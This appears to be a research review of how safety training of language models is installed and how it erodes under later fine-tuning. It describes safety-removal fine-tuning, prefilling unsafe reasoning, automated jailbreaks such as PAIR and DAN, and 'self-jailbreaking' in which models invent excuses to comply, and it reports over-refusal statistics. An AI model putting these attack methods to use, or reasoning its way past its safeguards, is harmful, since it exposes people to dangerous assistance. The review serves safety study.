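$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right]\le\rho$$

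Here $Q$ is a possible future version of the model, and $\rho$ is how far later training may move it. The worst $Q$ multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales, which shifts probability towards any low-scoring answers the model still gives. Substituting this into the objective replaces the average score on each prompt with

$$-\lambda\log\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

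A smaller $\lambda$ prepares the model for a larger change. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the expression becomes the ordinary average, and FRPO becomes GRPO.

Suppose one model's answers to the house-breaking prompt always score 0.9. Another model gives a perfect refusal, which scores 1, nine times in ten and a harmful answer, which scores 0, the rest of the time. Both average 0.9, so GRPO scores them equally. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value Sabbaghi and colleagues chose for safety, FRPO gives the first model 0.9 and the second only 0.45. Reweighting can't lower the first model's average, because all its answers score the same, but it would raise the second model's share of harmful answers from 10% to 94%.

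FRPO's theory assumes the most damaging change within a chosen distance. Later training on mathematics isn't designed to find that change, so it may do less damage than the theory assumes. The theory also doesn't cover changes beyond that distance. In practice, Mistral kept more safety after FRPO than after GRPO across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings. The improvement was smaller for Qwen.

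FRPO preserved safety without stopping the model from learning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Mistral solved 56.2% of the problems with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. FRPO also helped preserve mathematical ability. When two models that scored 73.0% on a mathematics test were fine-tuned on programming, the one trained with FRPO fell to 64.5% and the one trained with GRPO fell to 42.3%.

FRPO preserved safety better when the researchers let it change the starting model more, as long as the model stayed helpful. This counts against the idea that safety lasts longer simply because RL changed the model less. A larger change may be worth making if it removes harmful answers that later training could amplify.

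Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried GRPO as the later training, rewarding helpful answers to ordinary prompts. The models' answers became longer, including those to harmful requests, and every model lost safety. FRPO models lost less safety but also became slightly less helpful. Cho and colleagues had found smaller safety losses from RL than from SFT when RL rewarded correct mathematics or code. Rewarding helpfulness is riskier because it can teach a model to give detailed answers to any request, including harmful ones.

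### Ordinary fine-tuning with different objectives

Vennemeyer and colleagues varied the later training. They fine-tuned chat models, which already had their developers' safety training, on four tasks using six objectives:

- **SFT**, **DPO** and **ORPO** in their usual forms.
- **KL-regularised fine-tuning**, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.
- **Conditional fine-tuning**, which puts a control tag, such as "safe" or "unsafe", before each prompt.
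- **Inoculation prompting**, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to the request and doesn't adopt it generally.

All six objectives used the same small set of trainable weights and the same learning rate. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B had a similar ASR under every objective. From 200,000 tokens, ASR differed clearly between objectives. It rose fastest with SFT and DPO, and was lowest with ORPO in the longest runs.

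At 800,000 tokens, ORPO was slightly safer than inoculation prompting, with an ASR of 8.7% compared with 9.3%. But it solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while inoculation prompting solved 73.5%.

The pattern is less clear outside mathematics. The table shows Llama's attack success rate (ASR) averaged over five attacks and all training lengths, with a margin of error between 1.0 and 1.9 points.

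| Later training | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

These averages include the short runs, so they understate the differences in the long ones. On the last three tasks, the best and worst objectives differ by at most 1.6 points, which is too little to rank the objectives. On mathematics, KL-regularised fine-tuning had the highest average ASR, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that this method limits the loss of safety.

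The data also differed slightly between objectives. DPO and ORPO need rejected answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe ones, which gave those two methods safety information that SFT lacked. This might explain some of ORPO's advantage over SFT, but not its advantage over DPO. The researchers suggest that ORPO's SFT term keeps the model from changing much while the comparison between answers keeps it away from unsafe ones, but they didn't test this explanation.

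Besides resistance to attacks, the researchers measured how often the models gave answers typical of narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic people. Long training with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting made such answers more common, but training with ORPO or the KL penalty had no clear effect. Inoculation prompting therefore helped against attacks but didn't prevent this wider change in behaviour.

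The study didn't include online RL. The *RL's Razor* results suggest it would do less damage, but that remains a prediction for these tasks.

### Deliberate removal and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to make four chat models unsafe by training them to give harmful answers to up to 390 harmful questions. For DPO and ORPO, they used refusals as the rejected answers. They then tested the models on 1,900 other harmful questions.

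ORPO removed safety most effectively overall. The difference was largest for Gemma-2-9B, which gave harmful answers to 79.6% of the questions after ORPO and 51.3% after SFT of all its weights. But with SFT using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 13 examples were enough to compromise the other three models.

ORPO's success here is consistent with its success at limiting damage in the previous study, because the two studies used different preferred answers. When harmful answers are preferred, ORPO's SFT term, which DPO lacks, steadily pulls the model towards them. In Gemma's intermediate predictions on one harmful prompt, DPO had replaced words of apology with hesitation, while ORPO had replaced them with harmful content.

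The researchers then tried to restore safety using a public preference dataset. The table shows the change in Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful answers, in percentage points. A larger fall means a better repair. The SFT results are for LoRA.

| Safety removed by | Repair by SFT | Repair by DPO | Repair by ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −31 | 0 | −32 |
| DPO | +5 | −37 | −2 |
| ORPO | −34 | −76 | −38 |

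DPO restored safety best after DPO or ORPO had removed it, but did not restore it after SFT had removed it. This exception matters because SFT can remove safety with so few examples. DPO also made the model less useful, lowering its average score on four ability tests by 4 to 12 points in these three cases. The largest drop came in the SFT case, where safety didn't improve.

Zhang, Li and colleagues think DPO generalised better because it learned from comparisons between varied answers, while SFT and ORPO copied the answers' wording. Imitation may also have worked less well because the dataset's preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but not necessarily safe. When the researchers applied the repair to Gemma models that had resisted the original attack, SFT and ORPO usually made them less safe, by up to 40 points with ORPO.

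They also alternated removal and repair five times on Llama, using ORPO for both. Both became less effective with each round, and the model slowly lost ability. Earlier training evidently left traces that later training didn't fully erase.

The study didn't include online RL, but *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful RL with harmful SFT using the same amount of compute. RL undermined safety more and preserved general ability better, with a 25.2% smaller fall in performance on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues describe on-policy data as safer to learn from because it preserves existing abilities. But it doesn't preserve refusals if the reward favours harmful answers, and the abilities it does preserve make the resulting model more dangerous.

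Feng and colleagues also found that defences against harmful SFT gave little protection against harmful RL. Their own defence reduced the harmfulness score by an average of 52.4%, compared with 6.4% for existing defences. It trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with very little variation, which leaves RL few differences to reward. GRPO has the same limit when all eight sampled answers are refusals.

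### Which combinations have researchers measured?

No study tests every combination of SFT, DPO and online RL as the initial safety training and the later fine-tuning. The table shows which combinations the studies discussed here have tested. The last row covers chat models whose developers had used a mixture of methods.

| Safety installed by | Later SFT | Later DPO or ORPO | Later online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
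| SFT | *When Safety Routing Breaks* | None | None |
| DPO | Guan and colleagues; *When Safety Routing Breaks*; *LoX* | None | None |
| ORPO | None | *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (ORPO only) | None |
| GRPO | Sabbaghi and colleagues | None | Sabbaghi and colleagues |
| Developer's mixture | Vennemeyer and colleagues; *The Art of (Mis)alignment*; Cho and colleagues | Vennemeyer and colleagues; *The Art of (Mis)alignment* | Cho and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Feng and colleagues |

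The studies in the first column come closest to comparing safety training methods, but they used different models, safety data and tests. Their results therefore can't show whether safety trained with GRPO survives later fine-tuning better than safety trained with SFT or DPO.

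## What does training a model to reason about safety add?

Training a model to reason about safety before it answers usually makes it better at refusing disguised harmful requests. How much it improves depends heavily on the reasoning the model learns from.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the five-step method behind the company's o1 model and its successors:

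1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give this model prompts together with the parts of OpenAI's written safety policy that cover them. The model reasons about each request with the policy in view, then answers.
3. Score the results with a reward model that can also read the policy, and keep only the good ones.
4. Remove the policy from the prompts and train the model by SFT on the remaining reasoning and answers.
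5. Continue with RL, using the same reward model.

For the house-breaking prompt, the SFT example would contain the question, reasoning that describes it as a request for help with a crime and states the rule against it, and a refusal. The rule is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn it to reproduce the reasoning. Earlier methods such as constitutional AI used written rules to help decide which answers were better, but never included them in the input to the model being trained.

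The SFT step minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;(c,y)\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s,x)}\left[\log\pi_\theta(c,y\mid x)\right]$$

where $s$ is the policy text, $c$ the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $\pi_0$ the model that wrote the examples. Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between $\pi_0$ with the policy and $\pi_\theta$ without it, so training teaches the model to behave as if it could still read the policy. Filtering can take it further. If 80% of the responses written with the policy in view are safe and the filter removes the rest, the model learns only from safe ones.

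OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting StrongREJECT jailbreaks while still answering harmless XSTest questions. It also reports that o1's safety training generalised well to scenarios unlike the training data. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its safety training, so the comparison can't show what the policy, the reasoning or the RL stage contributed.

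The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the tests used jailbreaks designed against models that don't deliberate. He also argued that the method helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes within a written set of rules, but does nothing to make a model well-meaning.

### Safety reasoning from a thousand examples

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) applied the SFT part of the procedure to open models. They collected about 41,000 distinct harmful prompts and wrote policies for eight categories of harm. They then gave DeepSeek-R1 each prompt along with the relevant policy, and GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

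Fine-tuning on STAR-1 made five reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, safer. On average, their share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 54% to 94%, while their scores on mathematics, programming and knowledge tests fell by only 1.1 points. The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. The 7B model responded safely 93.3% of the time after training on STAR-1, but only 70.6% after training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples, whose reasoning doesn't cite explicit policies.

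To test whether the reasoning itself mattered, Wang and colleagues removed it from the examples and kept the answers.

| Starting model | Safe responses: before | After STAR-1 | After STAR-1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-derived 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-derived 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-derived 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
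| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B chat | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Training on reasoning helped the models that already reasoned, especially the smallest, but ordinary chat models became safer when trained on bare refusals instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reasoning's unfamiliar style disrupts refusals that chat models have already learned. This would fit the benefit Nguyen and colleagues found in base models, which had few refusals to disrupt. However, the chat models trained on bare refusals might also have refused more harmless requests, which these tests don't include.

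Models trained to reason about safety still refused many harmless requests. Two STAR-1 models refused about 31% of harmless XSTest questions. Adding harmless prompts modelled on the harmful ones to the training data lowered this to 22%, but also lowered the share of safe responses from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Why copied reasoning can disappoint

Training a model on safe responses from a strong reasoning model doesn't always make it much safer. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, had DeepSeek-R1 respond to disguised harmful requests without special instructions. They then trained four reasoning models on 1,000 responses that a safety classifier had passed as safe, plus 100 responses to harmless prompts. For the 7B model, this cut the success rate of PAIR, the attack that keeps rewording a request, only from 66% to 54%, a difference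 of six out of 50 test questions.

The researchers found five risky patterns in the copied reasoning:

- **Lack of safety awareness:** the model never recognises that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation:** it recognises the harm but wavers over whether to help anyway.
- **Weak vacillation:** it rejects the harmful request but wavers over the harmless-looking framing, such as a role it has been told to play.
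- **Harmful additions:** it gives away dangerous details while reasoning.
- **Inconsistency:** its final answer contradicts its reasoning.

Filtering made most of these rarer, but the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. For instance, a model asked to play a burglar who explains his methods might decide against giving instructions but keep debating whether to stay in character. Nothing it writes is harmful, so the example passes the filter, but a model trained on it may still learn to consider playing along.

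In a test with 250 examples per version, removing every pattern except weak vacillation didn't improve safety. Removing weak vacillation as well reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. But only 6.6% of the original responses were free of all five patterns, so the researchers instead changed DeepSeek-R1's instructions, telling it to refuse harmful requests immediately and not to look for other ways to fulfil them.

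They also tried short reasoning from GPT-4o, a fixed checklist of eight kinds of harm, and a stock refusal with no reasoning. The table averages the results over the four models. The first column covers plain requests, a persuasion attack and PAIR.

| Training responses | ASR, average | ASR, PAIR | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8% | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, default | 40.8% | 63.0% | 1.9% |
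| DeepSeek-R1, new instructions | 5.7% | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| Short reasoning | 6.8% | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Checklist | 4.2% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Stock refusal, no reasoning | 31.5% | 38.5% | 4.8% |

Short reasoning and the checklist did about as well as long deliberation, so the benefit seems to come from making a clear judgement before answering. Training on the stock refusal gave erratic results. The 7B model still had an average attack success rate of 63.3% after this training. Qwen3-14B's rate fell to 1.3%, but its score on a programming test also fell, from 63.9% to 25.9%.

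It is also unclear whether a model needs to learn the text of the rules. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that putting safety rules directly into the training data didn't help and proposes letting the model look up guidelines when it needs them.

These results add to the doubts about whether the TARS comparison was fair to SFT. In that comparison, the SFT model was also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with a learning rate 60 times the one that worked best for Zhang, Loye and colleagues, though they used a different model.

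### Drafting an answer before judging it

A user can disguise a harmful request, but an answer that fulfils it will usually still be recognisably harmful. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, therefore trained models to check their own planned answers, a method they call Answer-Then-Check. The model summarises what it would say, checks the summary against safety policies, and then either answers in full or refuses. The user sees only this final response.

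The researchers built 80,426 examples. An uncensored model answered the harmful prompts, and other models wrote the summaries and checks. More than half of the prompts were harmless, including many that imitated jailbreaks. Cao and colleagues used these examples for SFT. They also trained a version with GRPO, which for harmful prompts used the reward

$$r = \lambda_{\text{safety}}\left[R_{\text{safety}}(\text{summary}) + R_{\text{safety}}(\text{answer})\right] + \lambda_{\text{format}}R_{\text{format}}$$

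Each $R$ is 1 or 0, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. On harmless prompts, the model received a further reward for not refusing. Because the summary also had to be safe, RL discouraged the model from writing harmful drafts like those in the SFT examples.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack success rates (ASR) are from StrongREJECT, and the average covers plain requests and seven attacks. TAP is an automated attack that was not in the training data.

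| Training | ASR, average | ASR, PAIR | ASR, TAP | Over-refusal, XSTest | Ability, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.9% | 73.8% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary safety SFT, 262,000 examples | 28.3% | 67.1% | 39.6% | 5.2% | 54.5% |
| Answer-Then-Check, SFT | 9.5% | 30.4% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 59.8% |
| Answer-Then-Check, RL | 0.7% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 57.6% |

The classifier that judged these responses had also supplied the safety reward, which could inflate the RL model's scores. But two other judges also rated it the safest, with average scores above 98%. RL's advantage over SFT is much larger here than Jia and colleagues found when they compared RL on STAR-1's prompts with SFT on its responses. One reason may be that several of these attacks adapt to the model, which leaves more weaknesses for RL to correct.

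The RL version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 88.8% of harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, compared with 98.4% for the SFT version. This drawback of RL didn't show up on XSTest.

The Answer-Then-Check format clearly helped. SFT on 63,000 examples in this format protected against several attacks better than ordinary safety SFT did, even though the ordinary dataset was larger and supplied all the prompts. Models also needed few examples to learn the format. In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B stopped 89% of harmful requests after training on 500 examples and 94% after training on the full set, compared with 49% before training. Training made 15 passes over the 500 examples and two over the full set.

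It is less clear that judging a draft works better than judging the request. Across two attacks, Answer-Then-Check with SFT stopped 93.3% of attempts, while Cao and colleagues' own version of deliberative alignment stopped 90.0%. The two methods were also nearly equal on over-refusal.

### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) examines how models fail after SFT on safety reasoning. In about 15% of the failures, the reasoning and the answer didn't match, with either sound reasoning leading to a harmful answer or faulty reasoning leading to a safe one. Ordinary DPO compares whole responses, so it can't target the part that went wrong.

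Their method samples five responses to each disguised harmful prompt. GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response from 0 to 1, and the whole-response scores determine the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = w_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}} + w_a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}, \qquad w_r=\frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a},\quad w_a=\frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}$$

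where $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences in harmfulness between the two responses' reasoning and between their answers. Suppose the rejected response scores 0.2 for its reasoning and 0.9 for its answer, while the preferred one scores 0.1 for both. The differences are 0.1 and 0.8, so 89% of the weight goes to the answer, where most of the harm was.

Hu and colleagues trained four base models and tested them on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests reworded in 20 ways, including translation into other languages and encoding. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

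| Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | SFT, then DPO, no reasoning | SFT with reasoning, then weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% | 0.9% |

In the first two columns, which share the same prompts, reasoning improved safety in every model. Comparing the last two columns doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the DPO models also lacked reasoning and were trained on different preference pairs. When the pairs were the same, on Llama-3.1-8B, weighted DPO did better than ordinary DPO on both safety and general ability. The knowledge test used to assess usefulness doesn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

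The weights also depend on a noisy measurement. When Hu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, its new scores for answers correlated with the old ones at 0.91, but its new scores for reasoning correlated at only 0.58.

To test whether ordinary refusals depend on reasoning, the researchers disabled the early-layer attention heads that best distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but its share of safe responses barely changed, from 100% to 99.6%. This suggests that refusing these prompts takes little reasoning. Disguised requests might take more, but a model that starts with 100% safe responses can't be used to test this.

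### Does a safer teacher make a safer student?

In OpenAI's procedure, a model learns from its own reasoning, but in many open versions it learns from another model's reasoning. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested how much the choice of teacher matters. They paired seven reasoning models as teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) with six chat models as students (0.5 to 14 billion). The teachers answered the 41,000 prompts behind STAR-1 with the policies in context. The researchers removed unsafe responses, trained each student on the rest by SFT, and then continued training with GRPO.

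A teacher's own safety is evidently a poor guide to how well a particular student will learn from it. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses to the training prompts but didn't reliably produce safer students, and this was true even of some teachers built from the same base model as the student. The differences between students persisted after GRPO.

Small teachers harmed general ability more predictably. Training on the 1.5B teacher's responses cut the 14B student's scores by 48% to 57%, so a response safe enough to pass the filter can still be a poor example of reasoning.

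Deliberative alignment made student models more resistant to the PAIR attack. The training lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 68% on the Llama-3.2-1B chat model and from 68% to 18% on the Qwen2.5-7B chat model.

### Safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt

Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that had produced an unsafe response in a single try produced safe responses more than half the time. The students had learned to refuse these requests but didn't do so consistently. The unsafe responses still contained reasoning, so the students hadn't simply forgotten the reasoning format.

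Inconsistency matters more when a user can try again. If a model gives an unsafe response to a prompt 30% of the time, and each try is independent, the chance of getting at least one unsafe response in eight tries is $1-0.7^8$, or 94%. Testing one response per prompt therefore makes the model look much safer than it would be against a persistent user.

Pathmanathan and Huang then compared each trained student with its starting model. Token by token, the KL divergence between their predictions was lower on unsafe responses, as if the student had fallen back on its old behaviour. The difference was clearer in the models' internal activations. The researchers fed the prompt and response to both models and took the activation vectors $h$ at the final token in the same layer. They measured the cosine similarity,

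$$\text{sim} = \frac{h_{\text{student}}\cdot h_{\text{start}}}{\lVert h_{\text{student}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{start}}\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Unsafe responses tended to have a higher similarity, so the researchers proposed sampling eight responses and giving the user the one with the lowest.

The table shows how much this reduced ASR compared with taking a single response, averaged over all 42 teacher-student pairs. The reductions are relative, so a 35% reduction would lower an ASR of 20% to 13%. A negative number means ASR rose. DAN is a set of jailbreaks that ask the model to act without its usual restrictions.

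| Response chosen from eight | DAN, after SFT | WildJailbreak, after SFT | StrongREJECT, after SFT | DAN, after GRPO | WildJailbreak, after GRPO | StrongREJECT, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest similarity, layer 12 | 28.2% | 31.3% | 35.4% | 21.9% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Highest KL divergence | 19.1% | 17.0% | 31.9% | −14.2% | −11.4% | 24.8% |
| Most confident | −46.2% | −75.5% | −87.2% | −54.2% | −93.5% | −146.4% |

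Choosing responses by similarity still worked after GRPO, so RL hadn't removed the inconsistency. The responses the students were most confident in were unsafe more often, so confidence was a poor basis for choosing. After SFT, choosing by similarity lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a knowledge test. It also barely helped against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 68% to 66% for the Llama student and stayed at 18% for the Qwen one.

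Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe responses come from the starting model. The same selection rule barely helped in a control experiment comparing ordinary chat models with their base versions, so they attribute the inconsistency to the way students acquire reasoning. But the control models had also been trained much more broadly. Similarity to the starting model might partly measure compliance, because a helpful answer may resemble that model's usual output more than a refusal does, wherever the tendency to comply came from. This would also help explain why choosing the least similar response made the students worse at mathematics.

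## How does reasoned safety fail?

A model that reasons about safety bases its answer on that reasoning, so anything that corrupts the reasoning can make the answer harmful. An attacker can steer the reasoning, and some models reason their way to a harmful answer on their own, even after recognising that the request is harmful. Researchers have studied both problems closely, but there is very little evidence on whether reasoned safety survives later fine-tuning better than direct refusals do.

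### A second place to insert text

A reasoning model writes its reasoning before its answer, as part of the same stream of text, so someone can prefill the reasoning instead of the answer. If $c$ is the reasoning, the chance of a harmful answer to prompt $x$ is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x)=\sum_{c}\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\,P(\text{harmful}\mid x,c)$$

Safety training can lower a model's attack success rate (ASR) by making unsafe reasoning rare, or by making the model refuse even after unsafe reasoning. Ordinary tests barely distinguish the two. Suppose a model's reasoning is unsafe 2% of the time, and it gives a harmful answer after 80% of unsafe reasoning and 1% of safe reasoning. Its ASR is 2.6%, but rises to 80% if someone inserts the unsafe reasoning.

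The inserted text can change how safely a model answers even when it wasn't written as an attack. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started models off with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. When the text came from the least safe of five DeepSeek-derived models, the 32B model's share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. When the text came from the 32B model, the 7B model's share rose from 36% to 64%.

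### How much do reasoning prefixes matter?

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and several commercial models. They put the same text either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's response. Putting it at the start of the response raised the open models' average attack success rate by 34.6 percentage points with reasoning on and 41.4 points with it off, compared with 2.8 and 5.0 points when it was in the prompt.

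The paper attributes this to safety training mostly showing models harmful text in the user's turn, so they rarely learn to question text in their own. It also gives a short proof, but the proof assumes that nearly all the model's attention goes to the most recent tokens, which is close to assuming the result.

Their ASR counts a response as harmful if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful, whereas the TARS evaluation counted only the answer. With a strongly worded prefix, nine reasoning models gave harmful responses to 32.5% of SORRY-Bench requests on average, but harmful answers to only 16.6%, so in about half of the successful attacks only the reasoning was harmful. The classifier also sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it.

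Li and colleagues' safety ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their safety training. The three safest open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B) all reason, which led Li and colleagues to conclude that reasoning makes models safer. But the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also reason and were among the least safe, while Gemma-3-27B doesn't reason and was in the top five.

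Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a fairer test. Without any inserted text, four models had an average ASR of 16.3% on SORRY-Bench with reasoning and 9.3% without it. For final answers alone, the figure with reasoning was 10.8%, so most of the difference came from the reasoning text. The effect varied between models. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers from 7.0% to 13.3% but lowered GLM-4.5-Air's from 14.9% to 9.1%.

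Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning often made it less safe. After Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, rose from 7.9% to 58.6% when the attack text was in the prompt. In most model families, the larger models were more vulnerable.

The commercial models differed enormously:

| Model | AdvBench ASR, no attack | AdvBench ASR, with prefix |
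|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The low rates don't necessarily mean those models recover well from unsafe reasoning. Claude's service officially supported prefilling, but some of the others may not have let the model continue directly from the supplied text. Grok's service also had a separate filter that blocked some requests. These results are from January 2026 and don't show how models released since then would respond.

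### Refusal that disappears just before the answer

Some reasoning models seem ready to refuse until they start their answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict refusal from a model's internal activations, then applied it at every token of the reasoning.

In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then dropped sharply in the last few tokens, where the model closed its reasoning. In well-aligned models, it reached about the same level but dropped little or not at all. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

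The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Switching off the 3% of heads that most suppressed refusal brought the attack success rate below 10%. This is good evidence that these heads affect refusal, although the researchers warn that switching off heads can harm other abilities.

It is less certain that the model intended to refuse before the drop. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful topic. A high score during the reasoning could mean that the model had recognised the harm without deciding to refuse.

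Yin and colleagues also used the size of the drop to choose training data. They selected the 700 examples with the largest drops from a set of 40,000 safety examples and fine-tuned two DeepSeek-derived models on them. ASR on two tests fell from 19–38% to 3–6%. Training on all the examples lowered it to 1–2.5%. They didn't compare their selection with 700 random examples, which might have worked nearly as well because these models need so little data.

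### Reasoning that argues against refusing

Models can also use reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models trained on harmless data to reason about mathematics, science or code. For example, when one model was asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, it assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

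Attacks on the original chat models succeeded less than 5% of the time on StrongREJECT, compared with 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. These rates include fairly mild harm, because the threshold for success was 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so they explain only part of the increase.

The models could still recognize the harmful requests, classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked directly. To test whether the excuses themselves had an effect, the researchers had the model rewrite each sentence containing one until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The original sentences shifted the model's activations towards compliance and away from perceiving harm, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect. Artificially strengthening the perception of harm after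 an excuse also made the model refuse more often.

The problem affected both models that had learned to reason by SFT and models that had learned to reason only by RL. This makes it less reassuring that Cho and colleagues found RL on mathematics or code did little damage to safety on average.

One proposed remedy is to have the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains the model's internal state to reflect risk at that point, and reports a much lower attack success rate with no loss of reasoning ability.

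An early decision can't catch every harmful request, because the harm sometimes becomes clear only through reasoning. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this by scattering the parts of a harmful request through a long text. Two safety-trained versions of a DeepSeek-derived 7B model, one of them trained on STAR-1, refused every request that they could find in one piece. They were less reliable when they had to combine the parts, even though they were cautious enough to refuse 36% and 41% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

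### Does reasoned safety survive fine-tuning?

No study appears to have trained one copy of a model to reason about safety and another to refuse directly, then fine-tuned both on the same data. The closest comparison is *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026), which deliberately removed safety from six reasoning and ordinary chat models. Fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmful requests by 45.3% in the reasoning models and 62.3% in the chat models. Direct weight editing reduced them by 29.3% and 74.4%.

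The reasoning models refused less often to begin with, which left their refusal rates less room to fall, so these figures don't show that reasoning protects a model. A reasoning model may also have learned to refuse when it was trained as a chat model and learned to reason by training on mathematics, without ever learning safety through reasoning.

Harmful fine-tuning can overcome a model's safety reasoning. In *The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (2025), a DeepSeek-derived Llama-8B model complied with 96% of harmful requests after such fine-tuning. Its reasoning rarely addressed safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern.

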